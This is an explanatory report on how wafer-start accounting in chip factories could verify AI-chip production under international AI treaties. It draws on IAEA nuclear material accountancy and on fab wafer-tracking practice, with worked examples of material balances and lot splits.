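# Wafer-start accounting as a way to verify what a chip factory produces

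## What would a treaty count in a chip factory, and why?

Wafer-start accounting is a possible way to check how many chips a factory makes. The factory reports how many blank silicon discs, or wafers, it has put into production, and how many it has finished, thrown away and still has on the line. An outside inspector then checks whether the figures are consistent. Chip makers already keep such records for their own use. The records matter to arms control because several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would track or limit the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large AI systems.

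### How a wafer becomes chips

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across in advanced fabs. A wafer normally carries a grid of many copies of one circuit, which are cut apart into individual dies. The number of dies depends heavily on their size. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. That is enough area for 88 dies of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of the largest AI processors, but many positions are lost at the round edge, and the usual approximation gives about 65. For a die of 100 square millimetres, a plausible size for a phone processor, it gives about 640. Converting a count of wafers into a count of chips therefore requires knowing which design is on them.

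Most companies that design chips own no fab. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) puts the cost of a production line for the 3-nanometre generation at $15–20 billion and gives such rising costs as the reason most design companies outsource manufacturing. A fab operator that makes chips to other companies' designs is called a foundry, and the largest is TSMC in Taiwan. This matters for a treaty because the firm whose name is on an AI chip, such as Nvidia, is usually not the one that knows how many wafers went into production.

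A supplier outside the fab grows a cylinder of silicon crystal, slices it into wafers and polishes them. Inside the fab, machines lay a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating (lithography) and etch the pattern into the film. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and others clean and measure the wafer between these operations. The sequence then repeats for the next layer. An advanced logic chip needs more than 1,000 steps according to Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from a company that sells inspection software, and more than 1,400 according to Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026).

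After the last layer, the fab records the wafer as a "wafer out" and removes it from its production account. Technicians test the dies with fine probes, cut the wafer up, mount the good dies in protective packages and test them again, often at another site. For an AI chip, packaging also combines the processor die with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips from other fabs.

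A wafer start is the release of a blank wafer into this sequence, and the industry usually quotes a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) gives three months as the usual turnaround for fabrication, so a fab working at a steady rate has about three months' production in unfinished wafers. An inspector who knew the true number of starts would therefore know about chips roughly three months before they were finished.

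### Why begin at the fab

An agreement could instead look for AI chips in the data centres that use them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The paper also cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimated a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, and identified the facilities that house only 15%. Epoch AI was looking for large sites from public sources, so a government with inspectors and spies would do better. Still, a regime that relied on the search alone would have to repeat it for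 as long as new chips reached unknown buyers, whereas if every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, the search would have to succeed only once, when the agreement began.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips from manufacture onwards, because a missing AI chip is hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance and has no conspicuous physical trace. They count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest that production is even more concentrated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They write that TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that most AI chips come from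 versions of a single process generation that probably only two or three plants support.

Confidence in this bottleneck rests partly on lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which cost $150–400 million each according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. But older machines can produce finer features than their makers intended if the fab exposes a layer several times. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes 7-nanometre-class AI processors for Huawei this way, and SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* puts the volume at tens of thousands of wafers. A treaty that covered only fabs with EUV machines would therefore miss some that make AI chips.

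Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody today could secretly build a fab capable of making frontier AI chips, because the plant would be too large and complex to hide. If they are right, a government that wants more chips than it admits to would find it easier to make them in a fab that everybody knows about.

### Undeclared production in a declared fab

Undeclared production in a declared fab means chips made at a plant on the treaty's list but missing from its reports. If a fab reports 10,000 wafer starts a week but actually starts 10,200, then 10,400 wafers a year go undeclared. Satellite images would show nothing new, and every machine in the building could be on the register.

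*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) distinguishes a fab that under-reports what its declared machines produce from a declared fab with unreported extra machines and from a secret fab. In the last two cases, an inspector or analyst can look for the hidden machines or the hidden fab. When a fab under-reports the output of declared machines, the surplus wafers look exactly like the legitimate ones and travel with them, so the evidence is in the number of wafers.

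A fab could also report the right number of chips but misreport their kind, by recording AI processors as something harmless. Scher and colleagues think finished AI chips are easy to recognise, chiefly by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But the memory is only added at packaging, so an inspector looking at a wafer in the fab would have to go by the layout of the die. Somebody would have to check the designs separately, because wafer accounts only cover quantity.

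A treaty would also need to define the boundaries of a "declared fab" carefully. SemiAnalysis reports that two of SMIC's fabs share a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers from one building to the other. For production, they form one continuous cleanroom, but US export controls treat them as two plants and restrict only one. A treaty that drew the same boundary would leave a gap in its accounting, because wafers could cross it over the bridge.

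Counting wafers at the fab matters whether a treaty caps chip production or only requires new chips to be registered, though how much an undeclared wafer matters depends on the rule. Under a cap, it may put the state over its limit. Under a registration requirement alone, chips made from that wafer never enter the register, so the treaty's later monitoring of chip use misses them.

### What the proposals ask for

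Baker gives the most specific answer to under-reporting, in an appendix about a hypothetical treaty under which states report all cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. Instruments on the production machines, or on their power systems, would monitor how much the machines make. Inspectors would track the fab's purchases for undeclared manufacturing materials and continuously monitor its exits for undeclared shipments. Baker calls the scheme "not a policy suggestion" and offers it to show that methods with successful precedents in nuclear arms control could be adapted to chips.

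Baker thinks that one layer of the scheme, which combines these instruments with several kinds of inspection, could detect any attempted violation at least 90% of the time. That figure is a judgement, and the appendix doesn't describe a particular instrument or a trial of one. Each wafer goes through the lithography machines at least once for every patterned layer, so a counter on a machine would record passes rather than wafers, and the number of passes per wafer varies by product. Converting passes into wafers requires knowing each product's route through the plant, which means using the fab's own production records. Baker's estimate of inspection costs also assumes that inspectors can verify output without interrupting the fab, and Baker grants that costs could otherwise be much higher.

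Other proposals identify what to check but go no further. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would have inspectors compare a country's real production capabilities with its declared capacities, but acknowledges that they would need highly specialised expertise and that the method may be too invasive. Capacity is also only an upper limit on production. A fab with room for 10,000 wafer starts a week could report 8,000 and make 9,000, and an inspection of its capacity would find nothing wrong. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspections to confirm that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or only authorised designs, and lists silicon wafers among the materials that governments could restrict. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry to which fabs report production volumes,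 specifications and sales, but such a registry would record whatever the fabs reported, accurate or not.

Scher and Thiergart come closer to accountancy: their catalogue of verification mechanisms has an entry on inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs that "includes inventory audits." Inspectors would also use cameras and interview employees to confirm that a plant has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as high and the time needed as under a year. They rate the feasibility of tracking materials and components as medium, with one to three years of work, and leave the details of tracking chip production to future work. They call their estimates rough, and they assume that the great powers badly want an agreement and will let inspectors in. They also assume an opponent with a state's resources that is ready to spend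 billions of dollars on evasion, which a fab's ordinary accounting audits have never had to withstand.

Under Article VI of the draft treaty of November 2025, a technical body set up by the parties would coordinate the monitoring of chip plants so that all new AI chips are "immediately tracked" until they reach a declared data centre. Monitoring would begin when the processor and memory are fabricated and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. The treaty would also let its Executive Council limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit should allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth, while preventing a stockpile that would let a country leave the agreement and race ahead. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

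That annex matters because Article VI also halts AI chip production at any plant where tracking and monitoring are not feasible. Whether such a plant could make AI chips would therefore depend on having a workable method of counting. Scher and colleagues observe that even under a complete ban on new AI chips, someone would still have to monitor the fabs, for example to ensure that they were making only other kinds of chip.

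### The missing method

No proposal that calls for counting production at the fab appears to include a detailed wafer balance. Such a balance would add declared inputs to opening stock and compare the sum with what left the plant plus what remains, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. The gap is easy to overlook because so many proposals call for tracking. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, six of the eight proposals include some form of chip production tracking, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. Their own model regime follows every new chip from fabrication to installation. They treat it as technically sufficient but do not say how a verifier would establish that every chip produced had entered the system at the first step.

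The two large verification studies of 2025 focus on data centres rather than chip factories. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues take as their central problem how a state can prove that it is following rules about computations in data centres, and no chapter deals with fab accounts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use the term "compute accounting" for a check that resembles a material balance. The declared uses of a set of AI chips already in a data centre must add up to the total work expected from the readings of sensors such as power meters.

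Three papers from 2026 come closer to the fab but address different problems. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) studies how to show that nobody has tampered with a chip between its design and the end of manufacture. The fabrication monitoring in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is meant to detect chips whose performance has advanced in forbidden ways. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), inspectors do count chips, but at the customer's site, where they compare the chips and serial numbers they find with those reported to the US export-control authority. A chip that left the fab unrecorded would have no entry in those reports, so inspectors would not notice its absence.

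Fabs already count wafers for their own purposes. Siemens, which sells tracking software, describes a plant in which every step must be traceable for each wafer, but warns that data can go missing when a group of wafers is split or the production software has a gap. *Silicon Provenance*, from the industry association SEMI, promotes a continuous digital record from raw wafer to finished device, open to independent validation. Manufacturers want such records to trace defects and keep out counterfeits, but the operator who writes them is also the one who would have to deceive an inspector. Could these records still supply the method that the treaty drafts leave blank?

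## How does nuclear material accountancy detect a loss?

Nuclear inspectors already have the kind of method that the chip proposals lack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies it in states that have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors check whether a state has secretly taken uranium or plutonium out of a civilian plant, which the IAEA calls diversion. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes accountancy as the fundamental safeguard, which seals and cameras complement. As in a chip factory, the operator who keeps the accounts may be helping to hide the loss.

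### Drawing up the balance

Accountancy begins by defining a material balance area, which is a plant, or part of one, where the operator can determine how much material is inside and how much crosses the boundary in each transfer. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), a state may ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors can then, in principle, compare what enters the step with what leaves it without studying the step itself.

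The IAEA next chooses key measurement points, including the entrances, exits and stores, where the material is in a measurable form. Between these points, the plutonium may be spread through pipes and tanks.

From then on, the operator records every change. Receipts and any plutonium that a reactor creates add to the account. Shipments, measured waste, radioactive decay and accidental losses reduce it. Each entry needs a supporting document, such as a weighing record or a delivery note. The last physical count plus all changes since then gives the book inventory, the stock that should be present.

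At intervals, usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory to find out what is really there. Staff clean out the process equipment, measure the material and list it. In a large plant this takes about a week, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

Inspectors then carry out a physical inventory verification, checking the operator's list against the material itself. They rarely measure everything. Suppose a store holds 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the removal of 8 kg. Somebody who emptied whole cans would have to empty four. The IAEA's formula for the number of cans to check is

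n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of cans, D the number of empty ones and β the accepted chance of missing them all. With N = 500, D = 4 and β = 0.1, the inspectors must check 219 cans, chosen at random. For a 50% chance they need only 80. A diverter could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 cans. That would leave more faulty cans to find, but the inspectors would need a more precise instrument to recognise one.

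Finally, the operator closes the balance by calculating the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory. If a plant starts with 300 kg, receives 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg as product and waste, its book inventory is 400 kg. If staff find only 390 kg, the MUF is 10 kg. A negative MUF means that staff found more material than the books recorded.

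### Why a bulk plant never balances exactly

Nuclear plants handle much of their material in bulk, as liquid, gas, powder or large numbers of small pellets without individual identities. The operator has to measure such material rather than count it, and every measurement has some error. Powder also sticks to equipment and collects in cracks, where it stays when staff clean out the line. Some plutonium leaves in waste that is hard to measure. Even when no one has diverted material, the operator will therefore report material unaccounted for (MUF) above or below zero, and the inspectors have to judge whether the figure is too large for these causes to explain.

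They judge the balance against sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would give it. Sandia Labs' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to the laboratory's accounting software, derives sigma-MUF from the errors in each term. In outline, one multiplies each quantity by its relative error, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. If a plant measures 8,000 kg going in and 8,000 kg coming out, each with an error of 0.7%, the error in each flow is 56 kg. Ignoring errors in the stocks, sigma-MUF is √(56² + 56²), or about 79 kg.

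The relative error has a random and a systematic part. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next, so averaging 100 weighings of the same container reduces the random error to a tenth of that of a single weighing. Averaging doesn't reduce a systematic error, such as a scale reading 0.5% too high every time. Careful calibration can reduce the systematic part but never completely removes it.

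The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when a plant closes a balance: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, and 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, which extracts it from used reactor fuel. For a separate waste store it is 25%. Because these are percentages, the uncertainty in kilograms grows with the size of the plant, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

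For that amount, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) traces the numerical detection goals to an expert group that proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines rather than requirements. Cochran considers the significant quantities for weapon-usable material about eight times too large.

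### Setting the alarm

The standard example is Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, designed for 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. The fuel contains about 1% plutonium, or 8,000 kg a year. An uncertainty of 1% on that is 80 kg, so one standard deviation of the annual balance is ten significant quantities. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes this calculation from *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* by Johnson (2009), who formerly headed the IAEA's safeguards project at the plant.

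If nothing is missing, the MUF from repeated balances would follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation (sigma) of 80 kg. If inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 sigma, or 132 kg, chance alone would trigger it 5% of the time (the false-alarm probability).

Inspectors cannot reliably detect a loss of 132 kg, because if exactly that much were missing, the measured MUF would be above the threshold only half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the true loss has to be a further 1.645 sigma above the threshold, or about 3.3 sigma in all. That is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Losing a single significant quantity raises the probability of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

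Inspectors can detect smaller losses if they accept more false alarms, but the gain is small. The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm probability, and at that setting the smallest loss that inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting rises to about 318 kg. Lyman argues for accepting more false alarms, because the public has done so in airport security since the attacks of September 2001. But a false-alarm probability of 20%, or one false alarm every five years on average, would only lower the figure to about 199 kg, and only better measurement would bring it near 8 kg. Kuperman and colleagues also warn that frequent false alarms interrupt the plant's operation and may lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off.

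An operator can exploit this uncertainty without falsifying any records by removing some plutonium, correctly listing what remains and hoping that inspectors will attribute the resulting MUF to measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. Alternatively, the operator can list the missing plutonium as still in its container. The balance then looks normal, and inspectors can discover the false entry only by measuring the container themselves. The operator can also hide the shortfall with an entry that nobody checks, for example by recording 10 kg more waste than the plant discarded, much as a fab might overstate its scrap.

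### Items that can be counted

Some nuclear sites handle only items, such as sealed drums or reactor fuel assemblies, each with its own identity. If a reactor site has received 200 assemblies and shipped 40, it should have 160, and a careful count has no measurement uncertainty. According to the IAEA, the MUF of an item account should be zero. Any other figure indicates a problem that needs investigating, though it may be only a bookkeeping mistake. The IAEA evaluates MUF statistically only for bulk accounts.

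Wafers also come in countable units, so this is the more promising precedent for a fab. But a MUF of zero does not prove that the operator is honest. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Inspectors sometimes visit several sites at once so that nobody can show them the same item twice. They also have to establish that each item matches its label. If an item never entered the books and inspectors never see it, the balance shows no gap, because the item is missing from both the recorded inventory and the physical count.

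### How quickly must the loss come to light?

Detecting a loss is of little use after the state has finished its bomb, so the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had prepared everything else in advance. The estimate is 7–10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines detection time as the time available for detecting a step on the way to a weapon. It helps determine how often inspectors must visit.

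Cochran quotes the IAEA's corresponding goals from an earlier edition: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium outside used fuel, three months for the same materials inside it, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran finds the one-month goal too long because it exceeds the time needed to shape the metal, which was nine days or less for the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. Cochran also finds it too short because it leaves no time for diplomacy to stop the state.

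An annual balance cannot meet a one-month detection goal. More frequent balances help if the state takes the material all at once. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, about 160 kg passes through in a week, and a 1% measurement error on that is 1.6 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg would be five standard deviations, if measuring the material still in process added little error. But the plant cannot stop every week for a week-long inventory. The alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate the contents of the tanks while the plant runs.

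Slow losses are harder to detect. If a state removes the same 8 kg evenly over a year, each weekly balance is short by only 0.16 kg, a tenth of its sigma. Adding the weekly balances together doesn't help, because each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock, so these cancel and the sum is the annual balance. Sandia Labs cites work by Avenhaus and Jaech proving that when the pattern of a slow loss is unknown, no combination of intermediate balances detects it better than one balance over the whole period. The same is true of dividing a plant into smaller areas, though smaller balances can still show where or when material disappeared.

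### Checks from outside the balance

When one plant ships material to another, both measure it. The shipper/receiver difference is the shipper's figure minus the receiver's. If the shipper declares 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg. Inspectors test these differences statistically, as they test the MUF, and add them up over time to look for a trend. The check is valuable because a false entry at one plant has to agree with the other plant's records to go unnoticed. It is weaker when the same state controls both plants.

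Seals and cameras let inspectors keep relying on earlier measurements. After measuring a container, an inspector can close it with a seal that reveals tampering, and on the next visit check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. A broken seal doesn't prove a theft, so inspectors then have to remeasure the material to find out whether any is missing. Cameras record while no inspector is present and can reveal whether somebody has moved an item to have it counted twice. Kuperman and colleagues add that much of a reprocessing plant is a tangle of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that cameras and seals cannot cover, so these devices cannot replace the accounts where the accounts are weakest.

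### Miller's criticism

Lyman recounts a 1990 argument by the MIT physicist Marvin Miller that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plants that handle plutonium in bulk. One significant quantity is about 0.1% of Rokkasho's annual throughput, and the measurement error was about 1%. Miller calculated that a loss would have to reach 246 kg to be detected with 95% probability. His calculation is the same as the one above, but with a throughput of about 7,500 kg instead of 8,000. Miller regarded the detection goals as a fair test of whether safeguards work, partly because national systems strict enough to meet them would also deter theft by insiders.

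The IAEA judged plants by a looser standard, the accountancy verification goal, which it based on what measurement could achieve. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, explained in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990) that this goal was 250 kg for a large reprocessing plant and reflected the measurement techniques of the late 1960s. In the mid-1980s the IAEA decided against updating it, reasoning that a stricter goal would penalise operators for measuring well.

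Lovett agreed that existing safeguards for reprocessing were ineffective but thought they could be made to work. With modern methods the error on an annual balance could fall to perhaps 0.3%, which would reduce the detectable loss to about 75 kg. Near-real-time accountancy would reduce it further. Most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in buffer tanks, where instruments can measure its volume and concentration every few days. Lovett cited an estimate by Gupta and Bicking that such a system could detect a loss of 24 kg over a year even with errors of 1%, and reasoned that errors of 0.3% should make a loss of 8 kg detectable. Lovett thought the remaining obstacles were mainly political.

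This seems to contradict the result of Avenhaus and Jaech, but the test that Lovett favoured uses extra information, taking the plant's own past as a baseline. It adds up the successive MUF figures and checks for a change in the slope of the running total. The test is therefore unaffected by a steady instrument error, but it also misses a steady theft that began before the baseline was set, because neither changes the slope.

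Fifteen years later, Lyman reviewed the improvements that Miller had hoped for and found little progress, citing in part the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing, which was still 1%. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the IAEA set it in the 1970s as a benchmark that plants should be able to achieve, and a good plant may do better. Kuperman and colleagues report stronger evidence. In 2006 Johnson acknowledged that even with an uncertainty of 0.7–0.8%, the system at Rokkasho could not come close to detecting the loss of one significant quantity. At 0.7%, a loss would still have to be about 184 kg to be detected with 95% probability.

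Johnson replied that the IAEA needs further assurance from other measures, many of which inspectors could carry out during random visits at short notice. The IAEA has moved towards judging each state's nuclear programme as a whole. It looks for the hidden plants a state would need to process diverted material, and may relax its checks at declared plants if it finds no sign of any. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires great confidence in the IAEA's ability to find every hidden plant, and that a state could send the material abroad for processing. Johnson's measures and the IAEA's state-wide approach offer other ways to catch a diverter, but neither changes Miller's conclusion about the accounts of large bulk plants.

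### What the accounts have found

Large discrepancies have been common and slow to resolve. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Much of the plutonium was stuck inside the sealed boxes in which staff handled it, but the instrument for measuring it had an uncertainty of about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the diversion of a significant quantity. The operator resisted opening the boxes until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment. By November 1996, it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

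In 2003 Japan disclosed a different problem at the Tokai reprocessing plant, a cumulative shipper/receiver difference of 206 kg since 1977. It later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to fuel cladding, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

In 2001 the operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant and the European inspectorate, Euratom, described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. A broken pipe later leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. Nobody was trying to hide the loss, but it went unnoticed for eight months, until the plant's accountants saw an abnormal shipper/receiver difference in March 2005. They were the first to notice because several safety detectors were faulty. The goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a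 month, and 190 kg is nearly 24 significant quantities.

In 2011, inspectors at a laboratory in Iran found a 19.8 kg discrepancy in natural uranium metal and waste from old experiments. Iran's explanations and further analysis reduced the discrepancy, but part of it was still unresolved in early 2013. The amount was tiny by the IAEA's standard, which sets a significant quantity of natural uranium at 10 tonnes.

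Kuperman and colleagues do not report a finding that a state had diverted material in any of these cases. Lovett wrote in 1990 that the IAEA had told its governing board every year since 1977 that it had detected no diversion, and that the board should take this to mean that none had occurred. The discovery of undeclared material and activities at undeclared sites led the IAEA to overhaul its system in the 1990s. States may have left the declared plants alone because they feared detection, had easier routes to a bomb, or did not want one, and the accounts cannot show which. At a plant with a sigma of 80 kg, a year without an alarm is almost as likely after a loss of 8 kg as after no loss.

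## How does a fab identify and track its wafers?

Accounting for individual wafers requires a unique code for each one, which the supplier normally marks on the silicon before the wafer reaches the fab. The fab's central software, the manufacturing execution system (MES), links that code to a record of what happens to the wafer afterwards. Most daily tracking is by lot, a group of up to 25 wafers that moves through the fab under one identifier.

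### The mark on the wafer

The main marking standard for 300 mm wafers is T7, *Specification for Back Surface Marking of Double-Side Polished Wafers*, which the industry association SEMI revised in 2016 and reapproved in 2022. It defines a small rectangle of machine-readable dots on the back of the wafer. SEMI assumes that a laser makes the dots but does not prescribe a method. According to the software vendor Barcodesoft, the code in an earlier version held eight characters for the wafer, two for the supplier and two check characters. Check characters reveal a misread code, but they don't prevent someone from copying a valid code onto a second wafer.

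Two other standards cover marks in letters and digits, which people can also read. M12, SEMI's *Specification for Serial Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers*, defines a serial code that links each wafer to its entry in a database. M13, SEMI's *Specification for Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers*, adds details of the crystal, such as its origin and approximate electrical resistivity. *Major Revision to Specification for Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers* (Nguyen, 2020) described a plan to merge M12 into M13 and withdraw M12, because suppliers and users could not see why there were two standards. SEMI still lists both, each in a version from May 2023.

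Because the supplier assigns the code, a fab that leaves a wafer out of its own books does not remove it from the supplier's.

### Starting a lot

Inside the fab, 300 mm wafers travel in a front-opening unified pod (FOUP), a sealed box that usually has 25 numbered slots. Before production begins, the MES creates a record of the lot's identifier, product and route (the ordered list of steps), each wafer's code and slot, and the FOUP's identifier.

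Critical Manufacturing's *General Semiconductor Model*, a guide from a company that sells such software, treats the lot as a parent and its wafers as children. The lot's quantity is the number of wafers in it. The lot's record can also include the number of dies the fab expects from them, although fabs often add this figure only late in the process. A full lot of large AI processors, at 65 dies per wafer, would appear as 25 wafers and 1,625 dies.

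The start transaction releases a lot to its first step and adds the lot's wafers to the work in progress (WIP), which is all the wafers the fab has started but not yet finished or scrapped. A fab's total starts for a week are therefore the total number of wafers in the lots it released that week.

### Moving between machines

A lot returns to the same types of machine again and again. Gifford (1997), in *Analysis of Control Mechanisms in a Re-entrant Manufacturing System*, a thesis about a fab run by the computer maker Digital Equipment, already counted more than a dozen visits to lithography for one microprocessor. In an automated fab, each visit follows much the same sequence:

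1. A vehicle sets the FOUP down on the machine's load port, where a reader picks up its identifier.
2. The machine opens the FOUP, senses which slots contain wafers and sends this "slot map" to the MES.
3. The MES compares the identifier and the slot map with its own record. If they match, it assigns the lot to the machine, or waits for an instruction, depending on how the fab has configured it.
4. A track-in transaction records the start of processing and a track-out transaction its end, normally with the time, the machine and the recipe (the machine settings).
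5. The MES moves the lot to the queue for its next step.

SEMI has standards for most of this exchange. E99, *Specification for Carrier ID Reader/Writer*, covers the readers. E87, *Specification for Carrier Management (CMS)*, last revised in March 2024, covers the arrival and departure of FOUPs and the checks on their identifiers and slot maps. E90, *Specification for Substrate Tracking*, revised in November 2025, covers the wafers inside the machine. Under E90, the machine must be able to supply information about the wafers it holds, but the factory's system manages that information. A common reporting format would help an inspector, though the operator would still control the records.

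The slot map shows whether each slot contains a wafer, but not which wafer it is, so the map still matches if two wafers swap places or somebody replaces a product wafer with a blank. Critical Manufacturing recommends the map because checking slots can be cheaper and more reliable than reading every wafer's code at every step.

A more serious problem for a treaty is that these checks compare the wafers with the MES, not with what the fab has told inspectors. An operator could track an undeclared lot correctly in the MES and leave it out of the report.

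Counting FOUPs would not give a reliable total either. A FOUP may be partly empty, so multiplying the number of FOUPs by 25 gives only an upper limit. The fab may also move wafers to another FOUP when the old one needs cleaning, and a FOUP may carry wafers from more than one lot, so the MES attaches its transactions to the lot and updates the wafers' positions separately.

### Splits, rework and scrap

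Almost any lot can be interrupted on its route. If a measurement looks wrong, an engineer can put the lot on hold, which stops it from moving to the next step, but its wafers remain in the WIP. The *FabTime Newsletter* (2024), from the fab software supplier INFICON, describes a tool that displays every transaction recorded for a lot. In another issue, INFICON warns that holds lengthen production times more than most people realise.

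Suppose lot A417 starts with 25 wafers, numbered 1 to 25. After a lithography step, an inspection finds that the pattern on wafers 19 to 25 is misaligned with the layer below. An engineer puts the lot on hold and splits it. The seven faulty wafers become lot A417.1 and go into a second FOUP, while the other 18 stay in A417.

So far the new pattern exists only in the light-sensitive coating, so the fab can strip the coating and repeat the step, which is called rework. Wafer 22 breaks during the stripping, and a technician records it as scrap. The other six pass their second inspection. The fab merges them back into A417, which continues with 24 wafers.

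| After this transaction | Lot A417 | Lot A417.1 | Scrapped | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | – | 0 | 25 |
| Split | 18 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Scrapping of wafer 22 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Merge | 24 | closed | 1 | 25 |

The sum stays at 25 because splits and merges only move wafers between lots. Counting lots and assuming 25 wafers in each would give 50. Wafer 23's history runs from A417 to A417.1 and back, with two passes through the same lithography step. Wafer 22's history ends in A417.1 and records when, at which step and why it was scrapped.

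The lithography machine has processed 31 wafers for this layer, counting the six that went through twice. A counter on the machine would therefore not match the number of starts, even if it counted only one layer. SEMI has considered a proposal to add a "reworked" state to E90 so that machines and factory software could exchange more precise information about such wafers.

A lot's name does not reliably show which lot it came from. In Oracle's manufacturing software, one setting names a new lot by adding an extension to the parent's name, while another lets a single new lot keep the parent's name. yieldWerx, which sells software for analysing test data, gives the example of a company that splits a 25-wafer lot into lots of 8, 8 and 9 for testing, each with its own name. An inspector would have to follow the links between parent and child lots in the database and check that the wafer counts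 match at each link.

Scrap may also enter the record long after the damage. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) distinguishes wafers physically damaged by mishandling from wafers the fab processes wrongly, for instance by skipping a step or using the wrong recipe. A broken wafer is obvious, but a wrongly processed one may look normal until a later inspection or the electrical test at the end of the line. In a fab with a 12-week cycle time, a wafer ruined in week 2 could remain in the work in process (WIP) for another ten weeks. The WIP count would still be correct, because the wafer is physically there, but it would overstate the fab's future chip output.

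### Leaving the account

A fab almost always runs an electrical test on special patterns built into each wafer just before the wafer leaves. The closing transaction then subtracts the wafers that passed from the WIP and adds them to the total of wafers out. Gifford defines line yield as the fraction of started wafers that pass this test. For example, a hypothetical fab that starts 10,000 wafers a week and scraps 2% of them has a line yield of 98%, so about 9,800 wafers leave it each week when production is steady.

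Line yield does not measure how many dies work. In Critical Manufacturing's model, the main unit counted changes from wafers to dies around die testing. Any comparison between wafers out and finished chips has to convert between the two units.

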